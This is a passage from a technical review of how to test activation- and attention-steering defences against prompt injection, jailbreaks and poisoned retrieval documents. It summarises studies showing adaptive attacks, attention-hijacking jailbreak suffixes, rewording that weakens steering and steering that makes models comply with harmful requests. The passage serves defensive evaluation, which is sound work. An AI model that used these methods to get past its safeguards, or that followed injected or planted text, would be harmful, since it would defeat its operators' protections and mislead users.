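Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero. Against Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, the success rate was 2% with a benchmark's fixed attacks and 96% with an adaptive search. Against two defences that only change the prompt, it rose from as little as 1% to over 95%. None of the twelve edits activations or attention while the model runs, so these rates don't apply to internal controls. But many tests of internal controls share the original tests' flaw of using attacks that weren't adapted to the defence.

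The same thing happens when a developer improves the model itself. The US standards agency NIST found that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted attacks from earlier tests much better than its predecessor did. But when NIST staff and British colleagues developed new attacks for the upgraded model, the success rate rose sharply.

Later work gives no sign that newer models have solved the problem. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an attacking language model that learned from hundreds of rounds of responses. Every defence that relied on the target model to protect itself eventually failed, while an ordinary software filter that checked each answer for secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks. Dziemian (2026), writing for the company Gray Swan, describes a competition it organised in which 464 people made over 272,000 attempts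 to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and no model was immune.

### Zero successes and repeated tries

Even a perfect score leaves room for failures. The 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a test result. When none of $n$ attacks succeeds, its upper limit is

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 52 attacks, the limit is $3.84 / 55.84$, or about 7%, so a control that stopped all 52 could still fail about once in fifteen attacks. To bring the limit below 1%, the operator needs about 380 trials without a successful attack.

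The trials also have to be independent. Russinovich found zero successes in 52 cases, but those cases shared 30 documents. Counting documents instead of cases raised the upper limit on the attack success rate from 7% to 11%. Attacks that fail without the control shouldn't count toward $n$ either. If only 26 of the 52 attacks work on the unprotected model, zero successes among those 26 is consistent with a success rate of up to 13%.

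The interval applies only to attacks like those in the test. If one old text failed a thousand times, the upper limit on its success rate would be very low, but the result would be almost no evidence about a new text.

An attacker who can try again has better odds than the rate per attempt suggests. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

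$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each of $k = 24$ wordings independently has a $p = 0.7\%$ chance of succeeding in a given case, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 15%. Both values come from Russinovich's search, in which at least one wording succeeded in 3 of 18 cases (17%).

Treating attempts as independent worked well there, but they often aren't. In a second search, the attacker tried to change a detail of a legitimate tool call, and 30% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, that rate would break practically every case within 24 attempts, but the attacker broke only 13 of 18 because no wording worked on some cases. According to Weights & Biases, a maker of machine-learning tools, repeated attempts in the NIST tests raised average success from 57% to 80%. Two independent attempts at 57% would already give 82%.

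It is therefore safer to measure the effect of repeated attempts than to calculate it, and to report both the success rate per attempt and the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded. The rate per attempt is more relevant to an attacker who emails a million people once each, while the share of cases is more relevant to one who has time to keep trying a single target.

### Ruling out other explanations

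A control can do well in all four runs for reasons largely unrelated to its design. Comparing a steering vector with random vectors of the same size helps test whether its direction is responsible. One random vector isn't enough, since attack success in some of Russinovich's tests ranged from 0% to 48% depending on which vector was drawn. If direction makes no difference, the real vector still has a one-in-eight chance of beating seven random ones, so a test at the usual 5% level needs at least nineteen. A similar check for attention steering is to boost attention to an unrelated span of equal length.

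A control may seem to work against injections in general when it has only learned the examples used to build it. Testing it on wordings and documents that played no part in fitting or tuning can reveal this. During development, attacks succeeded 6% of the time against one variant of CounterSteer and 13% of the time against the version Russinovich eventually deployed. On new cases, the deployed version did better, with one attack in 24 succeeding against it and four in 24 against the variant. Those numbers are small, but two further comparisons pointed the same way. Testers also need to check new cases for near-copies of development cases. In one of Russinovich's test sets, 12 of 52 wordings differed from a development wording only in capital letters or a single space.

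A short output limit can make an attack look unsuccessful. A model that reasons at length before acting may reach the limit just before the harmful tool call, and an automatic scorer will record the case as safe. In 45 attacked cases where the limit had cut off the unprotected model, raising it from 768 to 4,096 tokens per turn increased the number of successful attacks from 7 to 23. All four runs need the same limit, since otherwise the control may look effective only because its limit was shorter. The limit must also be long enough for the model to finish, because an equal but short limit makes whichever version writes more before acting look safer.

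A model that has stopped acting will pass a test that counts only successful attacks. In Russinovich's comparison, a filter that removed most of the agent's tools stopped all 176 attacks but kept only 11% of benign utility. In a milder case, Zhan and colleagues found that repeating the user's request after each tool result looked like a strong defence partly because it made the agent produce more unusable output. The operator should therefore also count the cases in which the model takes no action or gives an unusable answer. If the unprotected model sometimes fails to act even without an attack, Russinovich rejects any setting at which the protected model fails to act more often. He set no limit in advance for cases where the unprotected model always acts, but he reports how often the protected model failed to act, which was never above 6%, and reads the suspicious answers one by one.

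A gated control can have a good ranking score and still miss attacks in use. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports an AUROC of 1.00 for Attention Tracker on a benchmark where it missed 69% of attacks. The detector ranked attacks above harmless inputs perfectly, but its threshold was in the wrong place. The operator should therefore measure misses and false alarms at the threshold the system will use.

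Testing a control at only one strength can suggest a safety margin that doesn't exist. A dose curve, which repeats the test at several strengths, shows how quickly protection and utility change. On the model Qwen3-30B, making CounterSteer's edit one-sixth stronger reduced attack success from 9% to 3% but increased the loss in benign utility from 5 to 20 percentage points. On gpt-oss-20b, weakening the edit by a fifth raised the success of one type of attack from 10% to 60%. At a much weaker setting, attacks succeeded in 48 of 52 cases, compared with 42 with no control. A curve this steep gives attackers a reason to look for text that reduces the edit's effective strength. Russinovich tried 14 ways of doing so and never reduced it by more than about 1%.

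## Testing with injected instructions

The best argument for internal controls is still that an attacker's text can't change a vector the operator adds to the activations. Russinovich's failed attempts to weaken CounterSteer's edit are consistent with this. A mathematical proof and a small test with override prompts, both from 2026, are more directly relevant.

### Override prompts

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (November 2026) reports a test in which researchers made Gemma 3 12B answer school maths problems in dense jargon, once with a written style prompt and once with a steering vector. They then added a system prompt forbidding jargon and requiring elementary-level English. The model dropped the jargon when it had only the written style prompt, but kept it when the steering vector was on.

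The paper prints one unsteered answer and one steered answer, and gives no success rate. The unsteered answer calculates a babysitter's pay, while the steered one talks about saving up for what seems to be a wallet and breaks off before any calculation. Either steering made the model stray from the question, or the paper compares answers to different questions. In the main experiments, the jargon vector also switches off after 150 generated tokens, so the rest of a longer answer is generated without it. A proper test would count successes over many problems, check that the answers are still correct, and include answers that continue after the steering stops.

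### No prompt matches a steered state

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) gives the proof. A function is surjective if it reaches every point of the space it maps into. A model maps prompts to internal states, and only finitely many prompts fit in its context window, so the states that prompts can reach are scattered points in a continuous space. Steering moves the model's state off one of these points, and the proof addresses whether the state could land on another.

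Take two different prompts, one with steering and one without. Let $\tilde h_i$ be the steered state at position $i$ of the first and $h'_k$ the ordinary state at position $k$ of the second. The squared distance between them depends on the model's weights $\Theta$:

$$\Delta(\Theta) = \lVert h'_k(\Theta) - \tilde h_i(\Theta) \rVert^2$$

This function is *real-analytic*, meaning that near any point it equals its power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance is not zero, so the function is not zero everywhere. If the weights are initialized randomly, the probability of an exact match is therefore zero, and an earlier result extends this to trained models. The theorem covers ordinary steering vectors. An opponent could choose a vector that forces a match at one position, but the states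 would then almost surely differ at the next.

The theorem holds for any pair of prompts, so it also applies in reverse. An attacker can't exactly cancel the steering vector by rewording a prompt, because no rewording puts the steered model in exactly the state that another prompt would produce without steering.

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three models of up to about 1 billion parameters, trying every token in the vocabulary one position at a time. The search recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations but failed at the first token when the activations were steered. In the steered case, the nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer.

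The theorem concerns exact equality. It doesn't rule out near matches, which might produce the same answer. It also doesn't cover models that store their numbers in rounded form, although a test on one such model gave similar results.

### The same behaviour by another route

An attacker wants a certain behaviour, whichever internal state produces it. Mishra and colleagues showed that text can stop a model from refusing, as steering does, without producing the same internal states. They gave Llama 3.2 1B up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. With 32 or more, the model often stopped refusing, but its internal states moved further from the steered states as the number of examples grew. In another test, an attack that controlled only the opening of the answer made Llama 3 8B comply with 93% of harmful requests, compared with 4% normally and 99% under steering. A version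 of the model trained to resist such attacks complied with none of these requests under the text attack, but with 91% under steering.

The same reasoning applies when the operator does the steering. Suppose that a model refuses whenever a refusal score $w \cdot h$ is positive, and the control adds a vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$:

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\, w \cdot v$$

The attacker can't change the second term but can influence the first through the context. These invented scores show what could happen:

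| Prompt | Score without control | Score with control | Gain from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wording that lowers the score | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| Wording that weakens the control | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wording that reverses the control | −1 | −2 | −1 |

In the second row, the control has the same effect as before, but the text has a stronger opposing effect. The last two rows can't happen in the formula above, but they can in a real model, where later layers combine the vector with information from the prompt.

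Le and Le (2026) measured this gain directly in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*. They used four kinds of steering to push five models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters toward traits such as conscientiousness, then asked yes/no questions that reveal the trait. Three standard rewriting programs changed words or characters in each question, staying close to its original meaning, to find versions that made the steered model least likely to give the intended answer. For three of the models and four of the traits, the average probability of that answer fell from 0.61–0.94 to 0.14–0.28.

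That drop doesn't show that the steering failed, because the rewriting may have changed the answer the model would have given anyway. Le and Le therefore compare the log-odds of the intended answer, LD, with and without steering:

$$\Delta\mathrm{LD}(x) = \mathrm{LD}_{\text{steered}}(x) - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{unsteered}}(x)$$

In the worst case, on Qwen3 14B, the share of questions with a positive gain fell from 74% to 10%. On the other 90%, the vector had no effect or pushed the wrong way. On the 30-billion-parameter model, with the same kind of vector, rewriting reduced the probability of the intended answer from 0.94 to 0.14 on one trait, but the share of questions with a positive gain stayed at 50%. Before rewriting, the probability was also 0.94 without steering, so steering had added no protection that rewriting could remove. An attack success rate would count both cases as failures of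 steering.

Rewriting the question shrank the gain from steering on up to 98% of questions for Llama 3.2 3B, but on only 50% to 70% for the largest model, where random variation alone would give about 50%. The largest model's results therefore don't support Le and Le's conclusion that rewriting weakens steering on nearly every input. Le and Le rewrote the question itself and used no third-party text. Their tests show that a fixed vector's effect can depend heavily on wording, but don't measure how often an attacker could exploit that by injecting text through a web page.

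### Suffixes that dominate the final positions

One way wording can have this effect is through attention. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied adversarial suffixes, which are strings of apparent gibberish that an optimisation program appends to a harmful request. They generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and examined the formatting tokens between the end of the prompt and the start of the answer.

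To find out how much a span $T$ shapes the last of these positions, they add up what its tokens contribute through all the attention heads of a layer. If $y_j$ is the contribution of token $j$ and $y$ is the sum over all tokens, the span's *dominance* is

$$D_T = \frac{\big(\sum_{j \in T} y_j\big) \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

The scores of all tokens sum to 1. In the upper half of the network, the suffixes were about one and a half times as dominant as other added text, including jailbreaks written by hand. In some layers, the suffixes supplied almost all of the attention output and the harmful request contributed almost nothing.

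To test whether this caused the jailbreaks, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to the final formatting tokens. Nearly all the attacks then failed. Blocking attention to other parts of the prompt or answer stopped attacks only occasionally. In the reverse test, they copied the attention outputs at these tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. High dominance doesn't guarantee success, though. The suffixes that worked on the most requests tended to have higher dominance even on requests the model refused.

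These findings led to a targeted control. Of all the contributions from the user's text to the final formatting tokens, it selects the 1% with the largest attention weights and multiplies them by 0.1. This reduced attack success from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2 2B, 16% on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by about 2 points or less. Like ICON, the control suppresses whatever draws the most attention, regardless of who wrote it, but it has no detector and is always on. The test used suffixes written for the unprotected models, so it doesn't show how well the control would work against an attacker who spreads the same influence over more tokens.

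Training a model to ignore injected instructions doesn't remove this weakness. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) broke two such defences with attacks on the models' attention mechanism, which succeeded in up to 70% of cases.

### When more attention doesn't help

In *\*\*Important\*\* You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) added text to students' answers to try to make automatic graders raise the mark. Across five grading models and three types of attack, the mark went up in 57% of cases on average.

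In one of the graders, Qwen3 4B, the researchers averaged attention over all layers and heads. When they inserted an injected instruction, the marking rubric lost about five times as much attention as other parts of the prompt, and the injection received more attention than the rubric did. They then compared three written defences:

| Defensive instruction | Place in the prompt | Attention it received | Cut in attention to the injection |
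|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the student's answer as data | Before the answer | 7.3% | 54.5% |
| Watch for hostile content | After the answer | 7.1% | 28% |
| Follow only the rubric when grading | After the answer | 9.0% | 32% |

The instruction that received the most attention did not suppress the injection best. Li and colleagues suggest that position and framing explain the difference, and the structure of attention supports this. Each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so only an instruction placed before the student's answer can change the keys and values that the model computes for the injected text. But the three instructions differed in both wording and position, and the comparison measures attention to the injection rather than the marks awarded.

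The policy's position matters for attention steering, which assumes that a policy works better when it gets more attention. If the policy comes after the hostile text, boosting attention to it won't change how the model has already represented that text. An operator can measure the effect of position by running the same attack with the policy before the hostile text and then after it.

Written defences also worked much better against some attacks than others. On Qwen3 4B, they reduced the average success rate of direct commands from about 60% to 23%, but the success rate of false grading examples stayed at about 84%. Those examples form a long series and contain no command for the model to ignore.

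### Capital letters

An attacker can attract a model's attention without an optimisation program. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (August 2026) changed only the case of letters in benchmark questions. On Qwen2.5 7B, putting the words of the correct answer in capitals raised the attention those words received by about 2.1 percentage points, and alternating between capital and small letters raised it by 2.8. All seven text models without a separate reasoning phase showed the effect, while the two reasoning models showed almost none.

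Again, more attention didn't reliably produce better answers. Writing the correct answer in capitals and everything else in lowercase improved Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by 1.9 points. Alternating case attracted more attention but reduced Qwen's accuracy by up to 2.9 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by up to 14 points. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that the unusual pattern makes the words harder for the model to interpret. The gains from capitals also overstate the benefit to expect in practice, because the researchers used the benchmark's answer key to decide what to emphasise.

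This study shows that an attacker can use capitals to shift a model's attention without access to the model and without changing a word. Nobody tested whether capitals make an injection more successful. In the role-confusion experiments, the surface style of a passage also affected how the model treated it. Injections that differ only in typography are therefore worth adding to a test set, especially for a control that acts on attention, and they take little effort to write.

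### Controls added for harmless reasons

Sometimes a control weakens the model even without an attacker's wording. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two vectors that a developer might add to make a product more useful. They built one from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a compliant and a refusing answer, and steered toward compliance. They built the other from 400 prompts with and without a request for JSON, a structured data format that agents often use to call tools.

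Both vectors worked as intended. Compliance steering reduced refusals of harmless requests on three older open models, with the largest drop on Gemma 7B, from 18% to 1%. JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON outputs by 6 to 13 percentage points. The researchers then sent the models 400 harmful requests, first directly and then through CoP, an automated attacker that uses the model's reply to rewrite each request. They tried two similar attackers, PAIR and TAP, on 50 requests. None of the attackers had access to the vectors.

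| Model and steering | Test | Attack success without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, compliance | Direct requests | 2% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, JSON | Direct requests | 0% | 11.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, compliance | CoP | 77% | 95% |
| Llama 2 7B, JSON | CoP | 77% | 89% |
| Llama 2 7B, compliance | PAIR | 10% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B, JSON | PAIR | 10% | 14% |
| Llama 2 7B, compliance | TAP | 20% | 34% |
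| Llama 2 7B, JSON | TAP | 20% | 26% |

The direct requests give the clearest evidence. Llama 2 complied with none of them before JSON steering and with 46 afterwards, so steering introduced all 46 compromises. On Llama 3, compliance steering introduced at least 146. The PAIR and TAP results are much weaker evidence, since a rise from 10% to 14% of 50 requests is only two more successes.

The measured damage also depends on which judge scores the answers. On another set of harmful requests, compliance steering lowered Llama 3's refusal rate from 25% to 11% according to one automatic judge, a drop of 14 points. According to a second judge, the rate fell from 86% to 30%, a drop of 56 points.

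Xiong and colleagues propose that steering changes how the answer begins. A safety-trained model usually refuses in its first few words, and if it starts differently, it tends to continue that way. The steered and unsteered models did differ most in their predictions for the first few tokens. They also found that steering moved most harmful prompts toward the harmless ones in a two-dimensional map of the model's internal states, but such maps distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive.

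This result is unsurprising for compliance steering, which pushes directly against refusal. JSON steering is more worrying because its purpose has nothing to do with safety. However, the JSON direction itself may not be the cause, since random vectors can also break refusals and the main tests don't include any for comparison. The steered models still worked, and an automatic judge rated their answers to ordinary questions slightly higher with compliance steering than without it.

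### What better training examples recover

Xiong and colleagues reduced the damage by adding safety examples to the data behind the compliance vector. They used 50 harmless instructions paired with compliant answers and 50 harmful ones paired with refusals. On Llama 3, the original vector raised success on direct requests from 4% to 36% in this set of runs, while the new one raised it only to 5%. Under CoP, success was 73% without steering, 93% with the original vector and 76% with the new one. The new vector still reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 1%, though the model refused so few that compliance steering had little to improve.

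That repair stops a vector from weakening the model. Le and Le tried to make vectors more robust to hostile wording, borrowing from adversarial training. They ran the rewriting programs on the questions used to build the vectors, then built new vectors from the rewritten questions. On rewritten test questions, the new vectors worked better than the old ones for two of the four methods, those based on average differences and on principal components. The benefit appeared mainly in the medium and large models. The method based on linear probes improved a little, and the one that adapts its intervention to each input improved almost not at all. Performance on ordinary questions mostly stayed the same.

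Even this partial recovery is hard to use. The best layer for the new vectors often differed from the best layer for the old ones, and the automatic selection method that Le and Le tested frequently missed it, so an operator would have to try each layer on attacked inputs. The rewritten test questions targeted the original vectors, so the improvement might also shrink against an attacker who targets the new ones.

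### Redirection, dilution or a weakened model

When an injection succeeds despite a control, the remedy depends on the cause. In *redirection*, the injected text captures attention that the control was supposed to direct elsewhere. In *dilution*, there is so much competing text that the control has too little effect, as InstABoost's formula predicts. In a *generally weakened model*, the control has damaged the model's resistance to injections, so they need no special wording to succeed. Raising the control's strength may help against dilution but can worsen the other two problems.

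The four runs, with the control and the attack each on or off, show that something has gone wrong, and a few extra readings help identify the cause. Gain here means the improvement in safe behaviour when the operator switches the control on.

| Reading | Redirection | Dilution | Generally weakened model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the injection when the control comes on | Rises | Follows the trend for other unmarked text | Shows no consistent change |
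| Neutral text of equal length replaces the injection | Gain returns | Gain stays low | Gain stays low or negative |
| Operator adds more harmless text | Gain changes little | Gain keeps falling | Gain changes little |
| Short, direct harmful request with no injection | Control helps or does no harm | Control helps or does no harm | Control makes failures more common |

Blocking attention from the injection to the answer is of limited use here. A model can't follow instructions it can't read, so blocking will stop almost any injection, whatever happened to the control. Stopping the attack this way shows that it worked through attention, but not that it redirected the control.

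More than one cause can also apply. The long series of false grading examples may both dilute the rubric and draw attention to itself. An operator can separate these effects by replacing the examples with neutral text of the same length. If the gain is as large under attack as without it, none of the three explanations fits, because the control is working normally and the injected text outweighs it.

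By these readings, the compliance steering results suggest a weakened model, because failures rose on direct requests with no injected text. The results of the formatting test by Luo and colleagues look more like dilution, because their control weakened as the harmless context grew.

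## Testing with poisoned retrieved documents

An office assistant that repeats a planted wiki page about the canteen's closing time is doing what its operator built it to do, not following a hidden instruction.

Some controls make poisoned documents more harmful. A model may ignore a retrieved document and answer from what it learned in training, which may be wrong or out of date. Operators can steer the model to rely more on its documents, which reduces invented answers when the documents are sound. But when someone has poisoned the documents, the same control makes the model more likely to repeat their errors.

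### One push for sound and poisoned documents

Suppose that a retrieved document contradicts the answer a model remembers, and that the model prefers its own answer by 1 logit. Logits measure log-odds, so each one multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The model then follows the document with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1}} = 0.27$$

Steering adds 2 logits in favour of the document, which raises $p$ to $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$. If a share $r$ of the conflicting documents is right, and the model's memory is right whenever the document is wrong, the model's accuracy is

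$$r\,p + (1-r)(1-p)$$

| | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if 90% of conflicting documents are right | 32% | 68% |
| Poisoned answers adopted | 27% | 73% |

Raising $p$ by some amount changes accuracy by $2r - 1$ times that amount, so steering helps on average whenever more than half of the conflicting documents are right. The control will therefore usually improve accuracy in a test on ordinary questions. But an attacker plants documents for particular questions, and $r$ is 0 for a question if the planted document is always the one retrieved. Steering then lowers accuracy on that question from 73% to 27%, while the average over all questions may hardly change. The operator needs to report the two rows of the table separately.

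These numbers are invented, and a real model's preference varies from question to question. If the model preferred its own answer by 5 logits, the same steering would raise adoption only from 0.7% to 4.7%. Poisoning should work best on topics the model knows little about, such as the opening hours of one company's canteen, which are also the topics operators add retrieval for.

### When the document doesn't answer the question

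Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested this kind of steering on real models. They asked whether steering changes only what it is meant to change, which they call specificity, and divided this into three parts. *General specificity* means the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. *Control specificity* means a closely related behaviour stays the same, in this case answering correctly from memory when there is no document. (This use of "control" is unrelated to internal controls.) *Robust specificity* means the related behaviour also stays the same under harder conditions, such as a misleading document in the prompt.

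One of their questions is who won the US college basketball championship in 1994. The right answer is the Arkansas Razorbacks. An altered document names the Duke Blue Devils instead, and the steering is meant to make the model give that answer. A third document, written by hand as a distraction, reports that the Kentucky Wildcats won in 1996. It is on the topic but doesn't answer the question, so the model should ignore it.

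Goyal and Daumé compared five ways of building the steering direction. The simplest subtracts average activations, and another uses the weights of a linear probe. A third trains the vector directly to make the wanted answers more likely, and a fourth combines this training with a probe. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, removes the part of the direction that overlaps with the behaviour the operator wants to preserve. For the other four methods, they added examples of questions without a document, paired with the original answers, so that steering would not change the answers the model gives from memory.

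The table shows the results before and after steering, with the range over the five methods.

| Model | Gives the altered document's answer: before | After | Right with no document: before | After | Right despite the distracting document: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 52–57% | 49% | 43–52% | 46% | 21–25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 76–82% | 42% | 39–47% | 25% | 1–8% |
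| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% | 60–67% | 32% | 25–32% | 22% | 4–8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55% | 63–69% | 18% | 14–20% | 14% | 1–4% |

Steering reduced accuracy with the distracting document by at least 10 percentage points in all twenty combinations of model and method, including those that used partial orthogonalisation, which is meant to protect related behaviour. This drop appears only in the last two columns of figures, so an operator who looked only at the first four would probably approve the control. Llama 3.1 8B is the clearest case, because the distracting document lowered its accuracy by only 3 points before steering, and steering then roughly halved its accuracy.

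The training examples may explain this. Every document in them contained an answer to the question, so they didn't train the model to distinguish between using a document that answers the question and using any document. Examples without a document can't teach that difference either.

The score in the last two columns counts only exact matches with the original answer, so a lost answer could mean that the model named the Kentucky Wildcats, made some other mistake, or worded the right answer differently. Nobody wrote the distracting documents to make the model give a chosen answer, so they were not real poison.

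The altered documents are closer to poisoned ones because they state a false answer to the user's question. Goyal and Daumé use them to stand for new information, so they count it as a success when the model adopts that answer. For an operator worried about poisoning, these success rates are attack success rates, and steering raised them by 8 to 27 points. The results of an earlier test of PASTA, which boosted a span containing an invented fact, can be read in the same two ways.

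Most of the methods did little harm to general abilities, but the directly trained vector cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general-knowledge test from 55% to 28%, a drop that would show up in any ordinary evaluation.

In the study, steering models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous produced a similar pattern. Llama 3.1 8B responded safely to 97% of plainly harmful requests without steering and to 87% to 98% with it. When a jailbreak text preceded the request, steering lowered the figure from 55% to between 25% and 36%, and by 5 to 18 points in the other three models. In both experiments, the weakness appeared only when the prompt contained text unlike the examples used to build the steering vector.

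### Text with no bearing on the answer

Even text about a different subject can change a model's judgement. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, asked five open models to accept or reject nine false claims about wind energy, and placed a short passage about unrelated everyday activities before some of the questions. The passages made all five models more likely to accept the false claims, by 4 to 27 points depending on the claim.

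The passages raised acceptance of false claims by 14 points more than they raised acceptance of matching true claims, so the models weren't simply becoming more inclined to say yes. But part of the difference may be a ceiling effect, because the models already accepted about 89% of the true claims without a passage.

In a second test, the models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, and the prompt contained all the facts they needed. Reviews of packaging and other irrelevant features more than doubled the probability of a wrong choice. Reviews praising the wrong product raised the probability that the models chose it by 19 points, and reviews criticizing it raised that probability by 17. A check that looks for documents promoting a product would miss the critical reviews.

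Labelling the source didn't reliably help. In a separate test about how cautious a decision should be, Zheng and colleagues moved the passages from a user message into a tool result. Four of the five models still shifted the way the passages suggested, and the fifth became less cautious after reading accounts of failures. A reminder to read the material critically reduced the effect of negative accounts by about 37% but didn't reduce the effect of positive ones.

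For false claims and products, the researchers measured the probability of two answer labels, and freely written answers may change less. They also didn't test any internal control, so it is unknown whether steering toward documents would strengthen these effects. The drop that Goyal and Daumé found with distracting documents suggests it could. A poisoning test needs at least a comparison with harmless, unrelated text of the same length. Otherwise, testers may blame the poison for a change that any added text would have caused.

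### Choosing documents for the test

Given these results, tests need more than one kind of document. The operator can run each of the following cases with the control on and off.

| Text retrieved | What the model should do | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answer from memory | The control damages what the model knows |
| Sound document that corrects the model | Adopt the correction | The control gives too little benefit |
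| Document on the topic that doesn't answer the question | Ignore it | The control makes the model use any document |
| Unrelated document of the same length | Ignore it | Added text alone changes the answer |
| Document with a false answer | Keep the right answer or report the conflict | Poisoning works |

The operator should first ask every question with no document and the control off. The questions the model answers correctly are the ones that can show whether a poisoned document displaces a right answer, and the rest can show whether a sound document corrects a wrong one. If the poison displaces a right answer only when the control is on, the result is an introduced compromise.

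Tests should also vary the number of passages, since the long-context results for SKOP show that a control can weaken as harmless text accumulates. Most retrieval systems supply several documents, so a prompt with only one is easy to build but unusual.

### When the model was right to override the document

Models sometimes depart from a document deliberately, or at least with good reason. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise documents that present a claim as the conclusion of a large scientific study. Each of the 940 documents has two versions that differ only in the claim. The model agrees with one claim and rejects the other, such as that a vaccine causes autism. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim faithfully 99% of the time when it agreed with it and 67% when it rejected it. The gap was 7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26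 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Some unfaithful summaries hedged the claim or added a correction. Others stated the opposite of what the document said, without any sign that the model had changed it. Zahraei and colleagues count all of these as failures, which is reasonable because a user who asks what a document says should be told. They apply this standard only to such requests. If the user asks whether to drink bleach, the model should intervene whatever its sources say.

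They compared Gemma 3 27B's activations on the two versions of 82 documents and found that most of the variation in the difference lay along a single direction. Steering along a direction built this way raised the share of faithful summaries from 76% to 93% in a test of 100. At a late layer, one end of the direction corresponds to "according" and its translations, and the other end corresponds to words such as "despite" and "unfortunately". They therefore call it an *override direction*. It seems to separate reporting a source from distancing oneself from it, and it does not depend on whether the source is true.

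The steering produced 17 more faithful summaries. If those documents had been poisoned, it would have made the model repeat 17 more falsehoods unaltered. Zahraei and colleagues don't say how many of the 100 documents contradicted the model, so we can't calculate an attack success rate from their result. But their opposing documents resemble what a careful attacker might write, since they make a false claim in the style of a credible institution. A user of a retrieval system may well take a summary such as "according to a large study, the vaccine causes autism" as the answer.

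The model's tendency to override documents isn't a dependable defence either. Even without steering, Gemma 3 27B reported 85% of the opposing claims faithfully in the main experiment, so most planted claims of this kind would have reached the user. When a model overrides a correct document because its own memory is out of date, the user gets outdated information.

The most useful summary of a poisoned document reports the document's claim and separately warns that it contradicts established evidence. The study counts such summaries as faithful. In another of its experiments, a written instruction to report only what the document says, without adding knowledge or opinion, lowered Gemma 3 12B's faithfulness on documents about social groups from 87% to 61%. Many of the model's faithful summaries had previously included warnings, which the instruction ruled out.

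An operator should count plain reports and reports with warnings separately, since a control that removes the warnings could keep the same faithfulness score. It may also help to switch the steering on only when the user asks what a document says. If the user's question comes before the documents in the context, an attacker can't use the documents to influence a gate that reads only the question's activations, because those activations can't depend on later text. The operator should also choose the steering strength carefully, because in a smaller test the effect of the override direction collapsed at about twice the best setting.

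### Truth directions that turn with the context

Researchers have found directions in the residual stream that separate true statements from false ones, and adding such a direction can make a model more truthful. But the direction changes when the prompt contains a document, which makes it difficult to steer toward truth instead of toward documents.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the change in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They told each model to support a statement in one run and to refute it in another, so that one answer was true and the other false. Subtracting the activations of the false answer from those of the true one gives a truth vector $v$ for that statement. They computed it with and without a relevant document in the context and measured the angle between the two:

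$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{\text{with}} \cdot v_{\text{without}}}{\lVert v_{\text{with}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{without}}\rVert}\right)$$

The angle $\theta$ between a fixed steering vector and the new direction matters because only the part of the vector that lies along the new direction pushes toward truth. The length of that part is $\cos\theta$ times the length of the vector, so it is half the vector's length at 60 degrees and zero at 90.

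The two truth vectors were nearly at right angles in the early layers. The angle between them was smallest in the middle layers, though never zero, and then stayed level or grew again. Documents that contradicted the model's memory turned the vector further than documents that agreed with it. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, contradicting documents turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than several kinds of random or mismatched text did. The difference was 12 to 17 degrees in Mistral Nemo 12B and only 2 to 5 degrees in SmolLM3 3B.

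A truth vector built from bare statements may therefore fit worst when a document contradicts what the model learned in training, as a poisoned document does. But the study tested no attacks, and the angle had no consistent relation to the probabilities of the model's answers. The results give operators a reason to build and test truth vectors with documents in the prompt, but they don't show that an attacker can turn a truth vector at will.

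Adarsh and colleagues suggest that a large angle in the later layers could flag a conflict between a document and the model's memory. This signal could be useful for referring cases to a person, but it couldn't establish whether a document is poisoned, because a sound document also conflicts with the model's memory when it corrects outdated information.

### Removing the passage that attracts the most attention

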